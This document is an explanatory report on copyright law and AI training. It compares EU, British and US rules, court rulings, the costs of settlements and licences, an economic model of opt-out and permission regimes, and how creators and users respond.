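The EU and Britain offer the closest comparison on timing, because the opt-out that British ministers dropped in March 2026 was much like Article 4. Creators objected in both places. British creators were defending an existing permission rule and won, whereas the EU exception was already law and still stands four years after ChatGPT appeared, with a disclosure duty added. Japan's looser exception has also survived, limited only by non-binding guidance.

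Besides the difference in timing, British ministers doubted that an opt-out would bring much investment. The EU is also slower to change any law because the Commission, Parliament and national governments all have to act, which keeps bad rules in place as well as popular ones. Still, the comparison suggests that it matters a good deal whether lawmakers act before or after people start paying attention, and that public opinion has less influence on a rule once companies rely on it.

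The EU's review is the best test of whether the early rules can be undone. The Commission proposed the latest copyright directive in September 2016, the EU adopted it in April 2019, and member states had until June 2021 to put it into national law, almost five years in all. If the Commission proposed a right to payment early in 2027 and the process took as long, companies would have to start paying in late 2031.

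## Estimating how much freedom AI companies keep

AI companies can keep training while the EU considers a right to payment. Their freedom depends on what the law bans, what a practice costs, and how likely a court or legislature is to reverse the rules. Estimates work best for one practice at a time, because a company may be free to scan a book it bought but not to download the same book from a pirate site.

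### What US judges have allowed

In the United States, judges, who don't consult polls, have so far done more than legislators to decide what developers may do. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in the same week of June 2025. In Andrea Bartz's case, Judge William Alsup approved the training and the scanning of bought books, but not the pirated library. In the other case, thirteen authors sued Meta. According to *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) by PayAuthors, a site that tracks these lawsuits for writers, Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books themselves. The authors therefore needed strong evidence of harm to their market, but they had none, and Meta won.

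The judges disagreed about piracy and competition. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification, whereas Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from shadow libraries as a step towards training. Chhabria thought that a flood of AI-written books could defeat a fair use defence if authors proved it. Alsup compared that complaint to objecting to schools teaching children to write.

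Neither ruling binds other judges. Alsup's is more useful to developers because it approves a method any of them could copy, but Anthropic settled before an appeals court could review it. In June 2026 the writers who sued Meta asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, citing differing rulings on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

### The first appeal and the New York case

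The first US appeals court to rule on AI training found against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court judgments. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages that were good and bad answers. The contractor's writers took many of the questions from headnotes, the summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to judgments in its Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves held for the court on 29 September that using the headnotes was not fair use, because Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a very similar purpose. Ross's customers saw only passages from the judgments, which nobody owns, so a developer can lose even if its product never shows the copied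 text.

Chatbot makers can distinguish their cases from *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* in several ways. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that Ross's system was not generative, that headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and that Ross competed more directly with Thomson Reuters than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do with the people suing them. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect the parties in pending lawsuits to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the rights holders' side. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the rule against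 owning an idea that people can express in only a few ways.

The Ross case also raised the question of whether a missed licence fee counts as harm. The trial judge had decided in 2025 that the effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough (Ballard Spahr, 2025). Both San Francisco judges refused to count lost training fees, reasoning that a company owes no fee for fair use. If other courts follow the Ross trial judge, every licence an AI company buys will help the next copyright owner prove that a market exists.

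The largest pending case is in New York, where *The New York Times* and other news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked the judge to decide the main questions without a trial. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. This supports the argument that ChatGPT rarely replaces a newspaper, though at that rate a service handling a billion chats a day would still produce 1,200 verbatim outputs daily. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that training on their articles and retrieving them live are both unlawful, and that publishing on the open web did not imply a licence.

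The US government has sided with OpenAI in its dispute with the New York Times. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, describes a brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that supports neither side. The foundation thinks training was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. Advocate General Szpunar made a similar distinction in advising the EU's top court, so developers can expect less freedom over answers than over training.

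Courts elsewhere have disagreed about whether a model itself contains copies. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that training had happened in Britain. The High Court then rejected the claim about the finished model, reasoning that the model didn't store Getty's pictures. A week later the Munich court ruled against OpenAI, whose models had memorised song lyrics. The rulings differ partly because there was evidence that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. A developer that prevents memorisation therefore gains legal protection in both countries.

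### What piracy cost Anthropic

In July 2026 a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that it covers more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of them. The payment is about $3,100 per book. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that the court awarded lawyers $101 million, which leaves about $2,900 per book. A publisher and author who split that equally would get about $1,450 each. Bartz can claim only for her two pirated novels, not for *We Were Never Here*.

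Anthropic could easily afford the settlement by the time the judge approved it. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so the settlement equalled about eight days of sales. But in the third quarter of 2025, when the company agreed to pay, its revenue was only $1.4 billion, less than the settlement. A cost that would ruin a company one year may be minor the next if its business is growing this fast, but a small competitor would not have that advantage.

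The total would have been much larger if it had covered every pirated copy. Anthropic took at least seven million copies, but many were duplicates or books whose owners had not registered them with the US Copyright Office in time to qualify. At $3,100 each, seven million copies would have cost almost $22 billion, about four months of Anthropic's revenue at the 2026 rate.

A company could also pay more per work at trial than in a settlement. US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per work if the owner registered it in time, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

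| Works | At $750 each | At the settlement rate | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 482,000 books in the settlement | $0.36 billion | $1.5 billion | $72 billion |
| Seven million books | $5.3 billion | $22 billion | $1.05 trillion |

A court is unlikely to award a trillion dollars, but even a small risk of the damages in the right-hand column gives a company a strong reason to settle. The public has some influence because a US jury can set these damages and can award more if it thinks a company behaved badly, although judges mostly decide fair use. In the New York case, $750 for each of the 10.8 million works would come to $8.1 billion. A court might count a whole newspaper issue as one work, which would cut the total sharply.

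### What licences cost

AI companies rarely publish what they pay for data licences. The News Corp and Reddit deals come to $50 million and $60 million a year. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. If Anthropic bought three licences at those prices, it would spend up to $135 million a year, less than one day of its revenue.

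Licensing prices for books are closer to the settlement rate. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered to license selected non-fiction titles to an AI company for three years at $5,000 each, split equally with the author. An author who accepted would have received more than an author got from the settlement for a book Anthropic pirated. The publisher chose the titles, which may have been worth more than average, but the comparison suggests that the settlement did not make piracy much more expensive than licensing.

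At HarperCollins's price, seven million books would cost $35 billion for three years. A developer wouldn't pay that much for books few people read, and many owners would accept much less. The price of the best-known collections is therefore a poor guide to what a general permission rule would cost. Most of that cost would come from finding and bargaining with millions of small owners.

### How the default changes the data

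*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert 2025), a study for the European Parliament, reports that when owners of images in LAION's web collection could state a preference, about 2 per cent opted out and about 0.07 per cent opted in. A developer would therefore keep about 98 per cent of the collection under an opt-out rule, but only about 0.07 per cent under a rule requiring permission. The owners were not offered payment, and Peukert's model assumes that more would opt in if they were paid, so the second figure is a lower bound.

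The model assumes that missing works reduce an AI system's value more than proportionally. It multiplies the value by

θ = σ^γ

where σ is the share of works available for training and γ measures how badly gaps hurt. Peukert estimates γ at 2.88. With 98 per cent of works available, θ is 0.98^2.88, or about 0.94, so losing 2 per cent of the works costs 6 per cent of the value. Owners who opt out are also unusual. Many are stock photography sites, so a model trained without them would be missing particular kinds of pictures.

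Data also loses value as it ages, so the model includes the supply of new works. It then compares the yearly benefits to consumers, AI companies and creators under each rule, after subtracting administrative costs and the cost of producing additional works.

| Rule | Total benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Statutory licence, with a fee that a regulator sets and no right to refuse | $98.8 billion |
| Permission rule, with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion |
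| Full exception | $79.8 billion |
| Opt-out rule without payment | $73.9 billion |

The opt-out, which governments usually present as the compromise, ranks last because it removes data without paying for new work. The statutory licence ranks first, but creators would get almost no income beyond the cost of making the additional works. Under the permission rule, creators would get $32.2 billion. Consumers would pay most of that through higher prices, and their benefit would fall from $96.7 billion to $54.9 billion.

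Peukert warns that these figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice. The inputs come from a survey of American consumers, one photo-sharing site and the cost of producing songs, among other sources. The model also gives no weight to a creator's wish to refuse, so it can't show that overriding the librarian's objection is right. But it does account for something most polls leave out, which is that people who say companies should pay would bear part of the cost themselves.

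How easily developers can afford a licence depends on the size of their market. By Peukert's figures, royalties and administration would total about $2.4 billion a year. That is about half of what customers pay in his estimate, which uses 2025 revenue of a few billion dollars, but under 4 per cent of what Anthropic alone would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. If creators' costs have not risen as fast as AI revenue, companies can afford a collective licence much more easily than when he wrote.

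### Whether asking everyone is possible

Developers argue that getting permission at this scale is impractical, and Peukert provides some support. About 13 per cent of in-copyright books in the EU have untraceable owners, and clearing rights can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising the work, before any payment to the owner. Using only works that have fallen out of copyright would leave developers with far less data. One image collection built that way has 12.4 million captioned pictures, compared with five billion in LAION's.

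Licensed models are the usual reply to the claim that AI companies need to train on work without permission. Adobe says that it trained its first Firefly image generator on its own stock library, openly licensed works and works out of copyright. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners released Comma, a small language model trained only on openly licensed and out-of-copyright text, and found that it roughly matched Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size. These models show that a developer can build something useful without taking work from unwilling owners, but not that one could build the strongest systems that way, since Llama 2 dates from 2023 and companies now train on far more text. Some of Adobe's stock contributors also complained that Adobe had used their work under existing contracts without asking them about AI.

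YouTube's Content ID software offers another partial answer. It recognises copyrighted material in uploaded videos and lets the owner block the video or earn money from it. By 2021 it had handled hundreds of millions of claims, and owners chose the money in more than 90 per cent of them. This suggests that software can manage permissions on a huge scale and that most owners will agree if they are paid. But Content ID serves owners who have registered their works, and large rights holders benefit most. The developers' argument is strong against a rule that requires a signed agreement for every web page, but weak against paying for books, news archives and music catalogues, whose owners are easy to find.

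### How likely the rules are to change

A court can order a company to pay for copying it has already done, while most proposed statutes would apply only from the day they take effect. Companies replace their leading models within months, so a law that takes effect in five years would come long after today's models were obsolete. Mark Lemley worries that the Blackburn draft might exempt existing models, which would be an extreme case of this advantage to developers.

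A developer can estimate its expected legal cost by multiplying the probability of losing in court by the likely bill. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that higher courts reject fair use for training, and that losing would cost $22 billion. The expected cost is $4.4 billion, or about 24 days of Anthropic's revenue at the 2026 rate. The 20 per cent is invented for illustration, and a company that couldn't survive a $22 billion loss should consider more than the expected cost. New claims also keep arriving. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new AI copyright lawsuits in that month alone.

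Legislators could also change the outcome without overturning fair use. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose a separate "learnright", an exclusive right to license a work for AI training. They argue that AI training differs from human reading because machines process text far faster and more cheaply than people do. A learnright would make a developer's victory in court temporary, but Congress would have to pass it, and it has not passed any of the bills on AI training.

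### The developers' options

Developers can reduce these risks in several ways, and the cheapest ones do little to satisfy the public.

| Option | Cost in money | Public judgements it meets | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| License from large owners | Tens of millions of dollars a year for a major publisher or site | Permission and payment, though the money may not reach the writers | Claims from everyone else |
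| Honour objections | Lost data, especially news | Permission, with silence counted as a yes | Owners who never learned how to object |
| Buy and scan books | Probably tens of dollars a book | Payment, if the copies are new | An appeals court may reject Alsup's reasoning |
| Use synthetic data | Computing time | None, if the model that wrote it trained on unlicensed work | A court may trace the problem back to that model |
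| Train in another country | Little, if the company already has data centres there | None | Rules that apply where the company sells the model |
| Offer investment for a change in the law | Billions, partly on data centres it wants anyway | Whatever the deal includes | A later parliament may undo it |

At an assumed $20 a book, buying and scanning seven million books would cost $140 million, compared with almost $22 billion at the settlement rate. This explains why Anthropic changed methods. But buying and scanning removes only the liability for piracy. If higher courts decided that training itself isn't fair use, the scanned books would be as much of a problem as the pirated ones. And if the copies are second-hand, neither the songwriter nor the librarian gets what they want.

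Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, can reduce the need for new human writing. However, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output degrade. Developers can limit this by filtering the output and mixing in human work. Using synthetic data does not resolve the objection that a company took people's work without asking, because the first model in the chain learned from that work.

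Training abroad protected Stability AI from Getty's copyright claim over training. Companies that can choose among data centres in different countries have the same option, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI could offer Australia investment in return for looser rules. Governments can respond by regulating sales instead of training. The EU, for example, requires companies that sell models there to respect copyright holders' opt-outs. A developer can escape that rule only by giving up European customers, which usually costs more than complying.

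Of these options, a collective licence or a large set of direct licences comes closest to what most people say they want. The leading companies can afford either, so they probably resist mainly because of the precedent it sets and the control it gives owners.

### Disapproval and use

More than a billion people use AI, although most people with a view object to how companies get the data. Creators show the same pattern. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) compares an Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries, 86 per cent of whom used generative AI, with a British consultation in which 88 per cent of respondents wanted licences in all cases. The two groups are different people, and Adobe sells generative AI tools. But a third of the novelists in the Cambridge survey also used AI, so some of the people with most to lose both use it and object to how companies get the data.

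Disapproval doesn't seem to limit demand much. Annenberg found that heavy users and non-users were equally likely to expect AI to harm privacy. If concern about data kept people from using AI, non-users should be more worried. Users would also lose a lot by leaving. Peukert cites estimates that users' benefit from AI is about ten times the industry's revenue, so an average user who boycotted it would give up about ten dollars of value for every dollar the companies lost.

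The billion people who use AI have not necessarily accepted its training on unlicensed data. Many use it because an employer provides it or because their competitors do. Hardly anyone has been able to choose between two equally good chatbots, one licensed and one not, and without a label people can't tell which is which. A fair test would offer both, labeled, at different prices and measure how much more people would pay for the licensed one. Until someone runs that test, the number of users suggests that people won't give up AI over its training data, but it is poor evidence of whether they would pay a little more for a licensed version.

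Creators' disapproval may have more effect on supply. Peukert reviews four studies of stock photo platforms, all of which found that contributions fell after AI arrived, by around a fifth in the cases he quantifies. In one, photographers whose pictures Unsplash had released for commercial AI training uploaded about 20 per cent fewer new pictures than photographers whose pictures it had not released, and their new pictures were less varied. In another, a platform that banned AI gained contributions while its competitor lost them. The studies can't show how much of the decline came from moral objection and how much from fear of lost income. Either way, a developer that depends on new human work could lose some of it without any change in the law.
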